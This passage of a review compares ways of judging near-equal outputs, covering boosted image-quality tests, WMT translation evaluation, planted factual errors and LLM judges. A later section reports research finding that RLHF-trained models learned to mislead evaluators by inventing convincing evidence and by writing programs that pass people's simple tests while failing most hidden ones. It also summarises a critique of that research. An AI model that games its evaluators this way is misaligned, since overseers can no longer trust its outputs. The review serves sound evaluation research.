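These averages include many easy pairs. When one image was the original and the other was only 0.25 JND away, viewers were right 52% of the time without boosting and 88% with all three techniques. By the formula used earlier for exam scripts, a majority vote would need well over a thousand viewers to be right 95% of the time without boosting, and three viewers with it.

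Boosting helped less when the damage was already easy to see. Beyond about 1.25 just noticeable differences (JND), amplification combined with zooming was less sensitive than plain viewing. One likely reason is that pixel values can't go outside the screen's colour range, so the program can't always double a large change.

A second experiment used only motion blur, at 30 levels spaced 0.1 JND apart. This time the reference image was usually another blurred version, with an amount of blur between those of the two images being compared. Viewers were right 55.8% of the time without boosting and 88.1% with it. For one photograph, a ranking from 10,000 unboosted responses had 40 of the 465 pairs in the wrong order. A ranking from 100 boosted responses had 42 pairs in the wrong order, and one from 1,000 boosted responses had one.

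Boosting makes a small gap larger, so measuring it takes far fewer responses. In the blur experiment, boosting stretched the scale by a factor of about 7.5, and one boosted response gave as much precision as 25 to 33 plain ones.

### The JPEG AIC-3 standard

The committee behind the JPEG image formats began work on a new test in 2021 because ratings were too coarse for high-quality images, and an existing flicker test, AIC-2, could show whether damage was visible but not how bad it was. The international standards body ISO published the new method, AIC-3, in February 2026 (ISO, 2026). It covers compressed images from good quality to mathematically lossless, where every pixel matches the original. An ISO draft defined good quality as a score of 4 on the five-point scale, so AIC-3's range starts roughly where ratings begin to saturate.

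Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues ran the first large trial, described in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images* (2024). They compressed five photographs with five codecs at ten levels each and collected about 440,000 responses. Boosting roughly doubled the measured differences, a much smaller increase than in the blur experiment.

In *Subjective Visual Quality Assessment for High-Fidelity Learning-Based Image Compression*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2025) tested JPEG AI, a codec that uses neural networks. They collected 96,200 responses from 459 people, enough to estimate the position of an image one just noticeable difference (JND) from the original with a 95% confidence interval less than 0.15 JND wide. They also tested 15 computer programs that estimate image quality without human viewers. Most rated the JPEG AI images too favourably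 compared with images from conventional codecs, perhaps because their designers had not planned for the kinds of damage neural networks cause.

Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026), in *JPEG AIC2026*, applied 36 such programs to 9,618 compressed images, with neighbouring levels about 0.2 JND apart. The closer together the levels were, the more the programs disagreed with each other about their order. Nobody can say which programs are right about these images until a planned large human study using AIC-3 is done.

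### Allowing "not sure"

Viewers in AIC-3 tests can answer "not sure", and the researchers count each such answer as half a vote for each side. Gustav Fechner, who founded the scientific study of perception, did the same in the 19th century, but later researchers mostly made people guess.

*Relaxed forced choice improves performance of visual quality assessment methods* (Jenadeleh, Zagermann and colleagues, 2023) compared judgements made with and without a "not sure" option. The study used pictures of dots because the number of dots is a matter of fact, while a slightly compressed photograph can look better than the original. Crowd workers saw one picture with 300 dots and another with 302 to 340, and were asked to pick the one with more. Each worker answered 40 questions with the "not sure" option and 40 without it. The analysis included 235 of the 254 participants.

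The option reduced the median rating for mental demand from 77.5 to 75 out of 100, but overall workload stayed at 57.5. Jenadeleh and colleagues also found that with it, the results fitted their statistical model better and matched the true order of the pictures more closely. They concluded that the option improves the method.

The raw counts are less favourable to the "not sure" option. Workers were right 71.7% of the time when they had to choose and 70.3% when they had the option, counting each "not sure" as half right. The estimated JND also rose with the option, from 25.2 extra dots to 27.1, so the workers appeared slightly less sensitive. If the option changed nothing else, workers who would have said "not sure" must have guessed correctly about 65% of the time when forced to choose. That figure is rough, since the difference between the two formats is only a little over two standard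 errors. But it fits with the Physics examiners, who judged about 70% of pairs correctly when they had no confidence in their choice.

Workers also rarely recognised that they were guessing. When they had to choose between 302 dots and 300, they were right only 55% of the time, yet when they could answer "not sure", they did so for 14% of answers. Discarding the unsure answers, or splitting them evenly, therefore loses some information about small differences and still keeps many guesses.

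### What ordinary viewers see

People don't normally view photographs with the damage doubled and flickering, so an engineer who relied directly on boosted scores might use extra storage space to remove damage that customers would never notice.

The researchers also collect some plain comparisons and use them to convert the boosted scores to the scale of normal viewing. Men and colleagues tried this with 200 boosted and 200 plain responses for each series of images, fitting a smooth curve that always rises. The conversion reduced the typical difference between boosted and plain scores from 11.1 JND to 0.48 JND and raised their correlation from 0.33 to 0.90. An error of 0.48 JND is still nearly two steps on their scale, though some of it comes from noise in the plain scores. In the first AIC-3 trial, the plain scores generally fell within the confidence intervals of the converted ones, and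 the converted scores were about twice as precise as scores from plain comparisons alone.

This answers the objection about the size of the damage, but only partly answers the one about its kind. A curve that always rises can't change the order of the images, so if magnification made the wrong image in a series look worse, the conversion would keep the mistake. Testolina and colleagues limit this risk by fitting a separate curve for each codec on each photograph, where a smaller file should nearly always mean more damage.

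The plain comparisons may not represent ordinary viewers either. In the JPEG AI study, the first screening rejected 51 of 98 sets of plain answers but only 46 of 600 boosted sets. The screening partly tested accuracy, so it may have removed people who were paying attention but could not see the damage. Zooming is also a problem because viewers see only part of the picture. For one photograph in that study, the boosted and plain tests showed different areas, and the researchers warn that quality in one may not hold in the other.

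Even an accurate JND score doesn't show how much people mind the damage. Sneyers and colleagues point out that an image whose colour has shifted by many noticeable steps may still look better than a slightly blurred one. They therefore used comparisons to rank the compressed versions of each photograph, and had viewers rate ten of those versions as anchors. Each anchor received about 100 ratings, which put the separate rankings on a common scale, much as scripts with known grades do for exam boards.

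### When there is no original

Zooming works on any image, but amplification and flicker need a second image for comparison. Sneyers and colleagues explain that without the original, viewers judge how appealing an image is rather than how faithful it is. Compression can smooth the grain out of a noisy photograph and make it look better than the original. Codecs that use neural networks can also invent plausible detail, and a viewer who has never seen the real scene may have no reason to object.

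Most AI answers also have no undamaged version to compare them with. Software could highlight the differences between two answers, a little like flickering between two blurred images. But the blurred images differed only in their amount of blur, and the researchers knew which had more. Men and colleagues warn that comparing images without the original does not work when a series mixes several kinds of damage, because two images can look very different and be equally damaged. Two answers usually differ in wording, order and content at once. Highlighting would show a judge where they differ, but not which one is right.

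AI-generated images have no original either. *TRIG* (2026) asked people to compare the texture of images from eight generators and two sets of real photographs, with ties allowed. A strong preference between the two real sets would have suggested unreliable or biased judging. This comparison helps check the judges, but it can't reveal defects that they all overlook. In machine translation, by contrast, judges can check each version against the source text, even though that text has no single correct translation.

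## Translators judging near-equal machine translations

Checking a translation against its source text is slow, and it gets harder as systems improve and their errors become smaller. The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) has run a yearly contest between translation systems since 2006. Its organisers have several times changed how people judge the entries, partly because the older methods stopped working well on good translations.

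### From rankings to marked errors

*Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) describes the main changes in WMT's human evaluation. In 2006, judges rated fluency and accuracy on five-point scales. The next year, WMT had them rank five translations at a time, hoping they would agree more. In 2016 it switched to direct assessment, in which judges score each translation from 0 to 100. This method needs at least 15 judgements per item to be reliable. As systems improved, judges using these scores began to rate high-quality human translations below machine output. WMT therefore adopted a method in 2021 in which experts mark individual errors.

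In this method, called Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a professional translator highlights each error, gives it a category such as mistranslation or grammar, and marks it as major if it significantly changes the meaning or minor if it doesn't. In the version Song and colleagues use, a major error adds 5 points, a minor one adds 1, a minor punctuation error adds 0.1 and gibberish adds 25. A passage with one major mistranslation and two minor grammar errors scores 7, and lower scores are better. This is still absolute judgement, although the translator doesn't have to pick a number.

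Error span annotation (ESA) is a cheaper version of MQM without the error categories. Annotators mark minor and major errors, then score the passage from 0 to 100. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that WMT used ESA in 2025 for all human-judged language pairs except English–Korean and Japanese–Chinese, for which it used MQM. The organisers expected ESA scores to be more robust than direct assessment scores because annotators mark the errors just before they choose a score.

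Agreement between ESA annotators varied widely across language pairs. For English to Egyptian Arabic, where the systems' average scores ran from 1 to 79, annotators' scores correlated at 0.96. For English to Chinese, where the averages ran only from 71 to 88, the correlation was 0.23. Agreement should fall when judges of similar skill face a narrower range of quality, although English to Ukrainian doesn't fit this pattern, with a correlation of 0.64 over a range of about ten points. To avoid uninformative texts, WMT had people judge only the half of the test material on which the systems' translations differed most.

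In 2026 WMT moved to a contrastive form of ESA, in which translators see several translations of the same document together, mark the errors in each and score each one separately (WMT, 2026). Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, several of whom help to organise WMT, designed the method because judging translations in isolation is noisy and expensive (*Contrastive ESA*, 2026). Cost became more important when Kocmi announced that people would judge every system, not only those that did well on automatic measures (*WMT26 General MT shared task*, 2026). In 2025 those measures had ranked one system first in nearly every language pair, but human judges then placed it considerably lower. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors from 48 systems in the data WMT released.

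### The same translations judged three ways

Song and colleagues tested what comparison adds to error marking. They used news translations from the 2023 contest, with 377 passages translated from Chinese to English and 104 from English to German. For each language pair, they picked five pairs of systems that an automatic quality measure could not clearly separate. Eight professional translators judged the Chinese–English work and ten judged the English–German work, in three ways:

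- They marked errors in one translation at a time, using MQM.
- They marked errors in two translations shown side by side.
- They saw two translations side by side and only said whether one was better, much better or about the same.

The same three translators judged each passage using all three methods. Song and colleagues converted every result into a verdict of A better, B better or a tie. They then measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

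| Translations | Errors marked, one at a time | Errors marked, side by side | Choice only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese–English, all five pairs | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Chinese–English, top two systems | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| English–German, all five pairs | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| English–German, top two systems | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.16 |

Marking errors side by side produced the highest agreement in every row, and it helped most with the two best systems. Except on those two systems, choosing between translations without marking errors was barely more consistent than marking errors in one translation at a time. Much of the benefit therefore came from comparing translations while also looking for errors. Song and colleagues suggest that choosing without marking errors is harder to do consistently because translators have to weigh accuracy, style and everything else at once, with no record of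 each version's errors.

These figures are all low. If we treat alpha as a rough measure of one judge's reliability, an English–German verdict on a single passage would need about 13 translators to reach a reliability of 0.8 when they mark one translation at a time, and about seven when they mark two side by side. Chinese–English would need about 14 and 12. WMT can use fewer because it ranks whole systems by averaging over hundreds of passages, but someone comparing two particular translations can't average this way.

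The advantage of comparison also depended on length. For the shortest third of the Chinese–English passages, which averaged 13 words, side-by-side marking raised agreement from 0.22 to 0.32. For the longest third, which averaged 53 words, it lowered agreement slightly compared with marking one translation at a time, from 0.20 to 0.17. In English–German, side-by-side marking still helped with passages of about 129 words, but agreement on bare choices fell to 0.16, below the 0.23 for ordinary marking. Memory may limit how well people compare longer passages, as Kelly and colleagues suggest for long essays, and many AI answers are much longer than 129 words.

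### What a second translation reveals

Song and colleagues give two translations of a sentence about coffee. In both, Brazil is the world's largest producer of arabica beans. One describes arabica as "a coffee variety commonly used by baristas to make coffee", and the other has much the same description in slightly different words.

Suppose the first translation had said "robusta" by mistake. It would still read well, and a translator who saw it alone might not check that word against the source. Beside a version that says "arabica", the conflict would be obvious, and the translator could settle it by checking the source. The second translation helps by drawing attention to a difference, much as flicker does with compressed images, so it can't expose an error that both versions contain.

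Seeing both versions does help translators treat a shared error consistently once they have noticed it. In the original pair, a translator who marks "arabica" as a minor fluency error in one version should mark it in the other too. Song and colleagues measured how often translators who marked an error in wording common to both translations marked the same words in both. Showing the translations side by side instead of one at a time raised this rate from 27% to 68% in Chinese–English and from 45% to 79% in English–German.

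Inconsistent marking creates false differences. If a translator marks a shared major error in only one version, the two scores end up five points apart. Removing these false differences probably explains some of the rise in agreement. It would also explain why ties in Chinese–English rose from 7% to 17% when translators marked errors side by side.

Part of the rise in consistency may come from a change in the translators' habits over time, because they marked single translations in 2023 and did the other two tasks in 2024. Consistency also rose between systems that never appeared side by side, from 27% to 47% in Chinese–English and from 46% to 64% in English–German. Song and colleagues think that making comparisons sharpened the translators' standards in general, but an extra year of experience could have had the same effect. If we subtract this general rise, seeing the two versions together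 accounts for about 21 percentage points in Chinese–English and 16 in English–German.

The consistency measure counts only errors marked at least once, so it also leaves out any shared error that the translator missed in both versions. Overlooking every shared error would not lower a translator's score.

### Choosing without marking errors

Ties were more common when translators only chose the better translation than when they marked errors. In Chinese–English, ties made up 19% of comparisons when translators only chose, 17% when they marked errors in two translations side by side, and 7% when they marked one translation at a time. In English–German, the figures were 16%, 12% and 7%.

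The problem was clearest with two English–German systems, Online-A and Online-Y, which produced very similarly worded translations. Online-A scored significantly better under both forms of error marking. When translators chose between the translations without marking errors, Online-Y came out slightly ahead, but the difference could easily be due to chance, and 37% of the choices were ties. Song and colleagues conclude that the coarse choice scale makes small differences hard to detect.

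But a tie may be the right answer. With no answer key, we can't tell whether a translator who called a tie missed a real difference or ignored a trivial one. Bare choices also separated some systems better than error marking did. For one pair of Chinese–English systems, neither form of error marking found a significant difference (p = 0.28 and 0.23), but bare choices did (p < 0.001). For another pair, the p-value was 0.21 for marking one translation at a time, 0.014 for marking side by side and below 0.001 for bare choices. Perhaps the translators preferred one system for stylistic reasons too slight or diffuse to mark as errors.

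The three methods put the systems in the same order in nine of the ten pairs, and Song and colleagues estimate that bare choices cost about a third less than ordinary MQM. If side-by-side marking costs the same as ordinary MQM, then by the formula for averaging repeated judgements, bare choices gave about 40% more information than side-by-side marking for the same money in Chinese–English, and about 15% less in English–German. Bare choice therefore looks like good value for ranking systems if the goal is consistency. However, it leaves no record of errors, so nobody can check whether a translator rejected a version because of a serious mistranslation or didn't notice the mistranslation when choosing the other version.

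One translator's work also complicates the Chinese–English results. When judging translations side by side, this translator marked about 6,900 errors, while the other seven averaged about 2,000. Song and colleagues removed every passage this translator had judged, which left 220 of the 377. Consistency rose by almost the same amount with those passages included, but they based the exclusion on the translator's behaviour in one of the conditions they were testing.

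### Side by side, judges mark fewer errors

If a second translation exposes hidden errors, translators should mark more errors when they see two. Song and colleagues found some evidence of this in Chinese–English translation, where major accuracy errors made up a larger share of the errors marked. Translators had previously classed some of these as terminology or style errors. But when the researchers reviewed 50 passages from one system, they found many accuracy errors that nobody had marked in the single translations.

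However, the total number of marks did not rise. The Chinese–English translators marked an average of 2,936 errors each when they saw one translation at a time and 2,642 when they saw two, even with the outlier's thousands of marks included. They seem to have found some errors they would otherwise have missed while leaving others unmarked.

Zouhar and colleagues got a similar result when they tested contrastive ESA. Nine systems and one human translator translated 97 English passages into Japanese, and professional translators judged the translations with one to four on the screen at a time.

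| Translations on screen | Time per passage | Errors marked per passage | Average gap between two judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 s | 1.9 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 |

Zouhar and colleagues recommend showing three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and brought the judges' scores closest together. But the judges also marked about a fifth fewer errors, and the average score rose by four points. Time per marked error fell by only 13%, so much of the time saved came from marking fewer errors. In a smaller trial with one translation at a time, a clearer guide and a rating scale with a description of each level raised the number of marked errors from 2.8 to 3.5 per passage, although each passage took longer.

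Fewer marks could mean fewer false alarms or more missed errors, and the human results can't show which without an answer key. Language models that mark translation errors seem to show both changes. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) compared their marks with those of human judges. It reports that when Gemini 3 Flash saw two translations together, the share of human-marked errors it found fell from 38.9% to 32.5%, while the share of its own marks that were correct rose from 49.1% to 53.7%. Its rankings of translations also improved, so a judge can get better at choosing between translations while finding fewer of the errors in each.

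The scores in contrastive ESA could also depend on which translations appear together. Zouhar and colleagues found that a translation scored slightly lower beside stronger ones, usually by less than a point. This matters little when software mixes the systems at random, but always showing a system next to the best competitor would put it at a small disadvantage.

### Looking again and taking longer

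A second reading of the same translation can also reveal missed errors. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), Riley, Deutsch and colleagues asked professional translators to review error marks on news translations from the same 2023 contest, in the same two language pairs. When translators reviewed their own marks, they deleted about a tenth of them and added 30% more in Chinese–English and 41% more in English–German. When they reviewed a colleague's marks, they deleted between a fifth and a quarter and added 59% more in Chinese–English and 55% more in English–German. Professionals evidently miss many errors, by their own standards, in a single careful reading.

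The second look also made translators agree more often on which of two translations was better, or whether they tied. Agreement between separate groups rose from about 53% to 57% in Chinese–English and from 57% to 65% in English–German. But reviewers did not judge fully independently of the first reader. When Riley and colleagues planted false error marks, reviewers left 13% of them unchanged in Chinese–English and 25% in English–German. Neither this study nor Song and colleagues' shows whether the same working time is better spent on a second reading or a second translation.

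Judges' skill and patience may matter more than either. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) had two new sets of judges assess English–Russian translations from the 2024 contest, by a human translator and the seven best systems. The first set used ESA and had good English but not necessarily translation experience. The second set, 13 professional linguists, rated each error's severity from 1 to 5. The last two columns show how many statistically distinct groups the judges could divide the eight translators into.

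| Judges | Median time per translated passage | Errors per passage | Groups, by 0–100 score | Groups, by marked errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original WMT annotators | 34 s | 0.65 | 2 | 4 |
| New ESA annotators | 2.5 min | 3.34 | 6 | 5 |
| Professional linguists | 6.3 min | 4.66 | 7 | 8 |

The new ESA annotators followed nearly the same procedure as the original ones but found five times as many errors. The linguists took 11 times as long as the original annotators, found seven times as many errors and could tell all eight translators apart. Both new groups saw all eight translations together, while standard ESA shows one at a time. This difference is unlikely to explain the extra errors, since judges in the Japanese experiment marked fewer errors when they saw several translations. Because Popov and colleagues changed both the judges and the time they took, we can't tell how much each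 contributed.

The linguists had no answer key either, and some of the extra errors may be matters of taste. But they put only 0.33 of the 4.66 errors per passage in the lowest severity level, which covers problems that even a native speaker might overlook. The human translation also ranked first by the errors the original annotators marked, but third by those the linguists marked. Popov and colleagues conclude that the best systems may now be more accurate than the human translator while still writing less naturally. Asking only which translation was better would have combined both differences into a single vote.

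## Answers with planted factual errors

Researchers who plant an error in an answer know which answer is worse, so they can measure how often judges are right as well as how often they agree. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025) did this with 100 pairs of factual answers. A small OpenAI model answered each question twice, in about five or eight sentences. The researchers then changed one to three facts in one of the answers, such as a name, a number or a date. They tried to keep the style the same, and they corrected any obvious errors they saw in the other answer.

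One question was about the architectural inspiration for the Leaning Tower of Pisa. The flawed answer says that the tower has nine storeys and that sabotage may have helped to make it lean, while the sound one says it has eight and attributes the lean to the soil. A judge who reads both can see that they disagree on the number of storeys and look it up. But the answers also differ in details that may be harmless, such as whether they mention a second possible architect, and the judge has to work out which differences matter.

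Three people judged every pair. They called a tie 18% of the time, and when they chose an answer, they picked the sound one 76.8% of the time. They were therefore right in 63% of all judgements and wrong in 19%.

GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, picked the sound answer 63% of the time when the researchers simply asked it which was better. With a longer prompt that told it to write its own answer first, it reached 78%. The researchers then added a fact-checking tool, which works in four steps:

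1. It splits each answer into separate claims.
2. It rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone.
3. It searches the web and marks each claim true or false.
4. It gives both lists of verdicts to the judge, which picks the better answer.

With the tool, accuracy rose to 81% for the simple prompt and 80% for the longer one. The first increase is convincing, but the second is well within the margin of error, because a percentage based on 100 pairs has a standard error of about four points. The tool's lead over people is uncertain for the same reason, although it grows if each human tie counts as half right, which gives people 72%.

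Giving GPT-4o a search engine and a code interpreter without these steps made no noticeable difference, so the improvement seems to have come from making the judge check every claim. The method also mixes the two formats, because the tool judges each claim on its own and the comparison comes last.

### Noticing and guessing

A simple model helps to explain such results. Suppose a judge notices the flaw with probability d, and always picks the sound answer after noticing it. (This d is a probability, unlike the gap d between two exam scripts.) A judge who misses the flaw picks the sound answer with probability q, for whatever other reasons. The chance of a correct choice is then

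accuracy = d + (1 − d)q

If the answers are otherwise equally appealing, q is 0.5. If the flawed answer is better written or worded more confidently, q is lower. The table shows the results when many independent judges vote on one pair.

| Notices flaw (d) | Picks sound answer otherwise (q) | One judge right | Majority of 101 right | Majority of 1,001 right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
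| 0.1 | 0.5 | 55% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 46% | 21% | under 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 52% | 66% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 58% | 95% | over 99% |

In the third row, a tenth of the judges notice the flaw and the rest lean slightly towards the flawed answer. A single judge is right 46% of the time, and adding judges makes the majority vote less accurate. Voting cancels noise that differs from judge to judge, which is why it can separate exam scripts of similar quality, but it doesn't cancel a preference the judges share.

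For a majority to be more likely right than wrong, d has to be greater than

(0.5 − q) / (1 − q)

That is 17% when q is 0.4 and 29% when q is 0.3. In the table, increasing d from 0.1 to 0.3 helps more than adding any number of judges.

In the experiment by Findeis and colleagues, the same model wrote both answers in much the same style, so q was probably close to 0.5. If so, the wrong choices were guesses, and an equal number of right choices were lucky guesses. People chose correctly in 63% of their judgements, chose wrongly in 19% and called a tie in 18%. By this estimate, they noticed a planted error in about 44% of their judgements and guessed in 38%.

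An average like 76.8% doesn't show whether more judges per pair would help. If every pair had a 76.8% chance of a correct choice, a majority of 101 people would almost never be wrong. But suppose people are right 98% of the time on 60% of the pairs and 45% of the time on the rest. The average is still 76.8%, yet a majority of 101 would get only about 66% of the pairs right, because it would usually be wrong about the hard ones. Three judges per pair are too few to tell these two cases apart.

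### What judges go by when they miss the flaw

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested whether a confident tone hides errors. They used hidden instructions to make language models answer cautiously or assertively, then asked crowd workers to mark several types of error. The workers saw two answers at a time and were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of about 60 answers in each style themselves. The table gives the share of answers with a factual error, excluding refusals.

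| Style | Marked by crowd workers | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers marked about half as many errors as the researchers in cautious answers, and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones. The exact ratios are unreliable, because the researchers' figures come from only about six flawed cautious answers and 14 flawed assertive ones. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But the workers missed most of the errors in the ordinary answers too, even though they could see a second answer and had been told to look things up.

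Agreement between workers was little help in spotting this problem. In an earlier experiment with a similar set-up, the workers' agreement about factual errors was 0.64 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Hosking and colleagues call good.

In that earlier experiment, the researchers combined four workers' marks by majority vote and averaged even splits. This hides some of the errors that individuals notice. If each worker independently spots 30% of the errors, the combined marks show only about 22% of them.

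Majority voting is the wrong rule when one judge can point to a mistake that someone else can verify. If each judge has a 10% chance of noticing an error, there is a 90% chance that at least one of 22 independent judges will notice it. An organiser who collects the judges' reasons can follow up that single report, and so catch some errors that few judges notice. In a bare vote between two answers, that judge's vote would count for no more than a guess. False alarms also accumulate with more judges, so somebody has to check each report, and all 22 judges may miss an obscure error.

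LLM judges can also base their choices on the wrong features. Findeis and colleagues asked them to compare correct solutions to hard programming problems with wrong ones written by GPT-4. Without tools, the judges picked the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time. The researchers suspect that the judges favoured GPT-4's style, since most of them were versions of that model. When a tool ran the programs, accuracy rose from 38% to 72% for the judge with the longer prompt. The results without the tool are an example of the third row of the table, and repeating the question would have confirmed the wrong choice.

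### Irrelevant features in exam scripts

Trained examiners can also respond to features that should not count. In *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, Chambers and Cunningham (2022) studied this using scripts from a GCSE Physical Education exam marked out of 60. Volunteers copied out two versions of each of 40 scripts, and both versions deserved the same mark. The second version was neater in ten scripts, had easier handwriting in another ten, and had better spelling, punctuation and grammar in another ten. In the last ten, it had blanks in place of some wrong answers that would have earned no marks.

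Ten experienced examiners each ranked 20 packs of four scripts, and none saw both versions of the same script. Neatness and spelling made little difference. Leaving questions blank lowered a script's position by the equivalent of about five marks (p = 0.026), and clearer handwriting raised it by nearly as much (p = 0.054). With only ten scripts per feature and four tests, neither result is firm. But an earlier experiment by Bramley with chemistry scripts also found that blanks counted against a script more than wrong answers did, by about two marks, though the difference was not statistically significant.

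The blanks had an effect of 1.04 logits on the Bradley–Terry scale, so a script with wrong answers would beat an otherwise identical one with blanks in about 74% of comparisons. If the script with blanks were the better of the two because of a hidden merit, q would be 0.26, and about a third of the judges would have to notice the merit for the majority to choose correctly.

The usual checks did not reveal the problem. SSR was a respectable 0.8, and the examiners' decisions fitted the statistical model. Chambers and Cunningham also point out that comparison, unlike marking, leaves no record of why a judge preferred a script, so an organiser can't correct the result later. An ordinary mark scheme would have given zero for both a blank and a wrong answer.

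### Why essay research rarely meets this problem

Most studies of comparative judgement in education have no answer key that could show the majority of judges to be wrong. Chambers and Cunningham quote the view that the judges' "collective expertise defines the final rank order". If experienced English teachers all prefer one essay, that is good evidence, perhaps the best available, that the essay is better, and any fault that none of them minds may be minor.

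When researchers want to measure the consensus among teachers, disagreement between teachers is mainly noise or a difference in taste, and adding teachers brings the result closer to that consensus. But a factual answer has a standard outside the panel, so a wrong number of storeys for the Leaning Tower is still wrong however many judges overlook it.

The essay studies therefore provide plenty of evidence on how quickly each format reaches a stable ranking, but little on whether either exposes a hidden error. Their validity problem is usually which features the judges should value. Chambers and Cunningham could detect a bias because they had made pairs of scripts that deserved the same mark, much as other researchers plant errors. They also mention a study in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared descriptions of mathematical proof. The two groups' scores were only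 modestly correlated, and the non-mathematicians did not produce a reliable ranking. The researchers could at least see from this that something was wrong, which they could not have done if the same polished style had impressed all the non-mathematicians.

### Wrong answers that persuade

In the examples so far, persuasive style was an accident, but training a model to produce whatever judges approve of can also select for it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect on people. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to earn high scores from a stand-in for human judges, usually a reward model.

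In the first task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. Both tasks required absolute judgements, because evaluators saw only one model output at a time. Wen and colleagues ran the reading task with two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbots.

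| Task | Evaluators' errors, before and after training | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, specialised reward model | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. In the first row, the evaluators did worse than chance after the models were trained. They put in no less effort than before. In the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after the models' training, and in programming they took slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards.

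After training, the reading model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model's wrong programs often passed all of an evaluator's tests, usually three to five simple ones, while the original model's wrong programs tended to fail the first. In one example, a program that passed all the evaluator's tests passed only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for an earlier program that evaluators could easily reject. Training removed the mistakes that people knew how to look for, which directly lowers d.

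Later work has cast doubt on the cause. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026) examined the code and found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models weren't given the passages at all. A model trained this way can learn to sound right but not to answer correctly. When the critics restored the passages and let a newer model reason before answering, training with the general reward model raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. Wen and colleagues defended the missing passages as realistic, saying that human judges often can't check a long source either.

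The critique seriously weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, although the critics accept that the risk is plausible. They didn't repeat the human experiment and tested only one of the three set-ups. They also found shortened inputs in the programming task, but the problem was less severe there. Regardless of how the persuasive answers came about, people accepted most of the wrong ones in the reading task.

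The time limit must have contributed to that. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. An evaluator with three minutes had to rely heavily on the argument, which supported only one of the two answers. Wen and colleagues did not test whether an argument for the other answer would have helped.

### Checking claims or comparing answers

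As with translations, a second answer can expose an error only where the two answers conflict, so it doesn't help when the accurate answer never mentions the subject of the error. A fact-checking rubric makes the judge examine every claim, so it should raise d more when the answers cover different points, provided the judge has the time and knowledge to follow it.

The direct tests so far have used language models as judges. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered versions of answers from GPT-4 Turbo. Of these alterations, 1,884 introduced an error and the rest were harmless. Five models judged the answers one at a time, in pairs and against a correct reference answer. Some of the single scores used a rubric or told the model which quality to check. Even the best models and methods missed more than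 half of the errors on average. Single scoring and pairwise comparison both had serious weaknesses, while judging against the reference answer worked better.

A reference answer has the advantages of a second answer without leaving the judge unsure which one is wrong. This may also explain why GPT-4o did so much better in Findeis and colleagues' study when it wrote its own answer first. Its draft could serve as a rough reference, though it wouldn't help with facts the model had wrong.

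These models are now old, but explicit checking also does better in newer studies. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) tested several ways of scoring answers with increasing numbers of planted errors. When language models simply judged factual accuracy, their scores tracked the number of errors less reliably than those from methods with more explicit checks. One efficient alternative used a language model to split the answer into sentences and a second, specialised model to check them. All of these methods score one answer at a time, so the study doesn't compare checking claims with choosing between two answers.

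*Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026) planted errors in work judged by models that handle both images and text. When these models scored one answer at a time, they often identified an error in their written explanations but did not reflect it in their scores. The gap between explanation and judgement was smaller when they compared two answers. A rubric with a fixed penalty for each error might close the gap for single scores, as the fixed penalties do in translation.

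The same study found, however, that comparison was the least stable method for two equally good answers, and single scoring the most stable. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) tested how much irrelevant features affect each method. They took pairs of answers and rewrote the one an LLM judge had rejected to make it more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judge's preference flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared the answers and 9% when it scored them separately.

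Some of that robustness may be insensitivity. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time. A judge that usually gives two answers the same score will rarely rank them in the wrong order, but it may also miss real differences. In speech, *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports that one judge's scores hardly changed when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a recording, yet in comparisons the same judge preferred the padded version only about 7% of the time.

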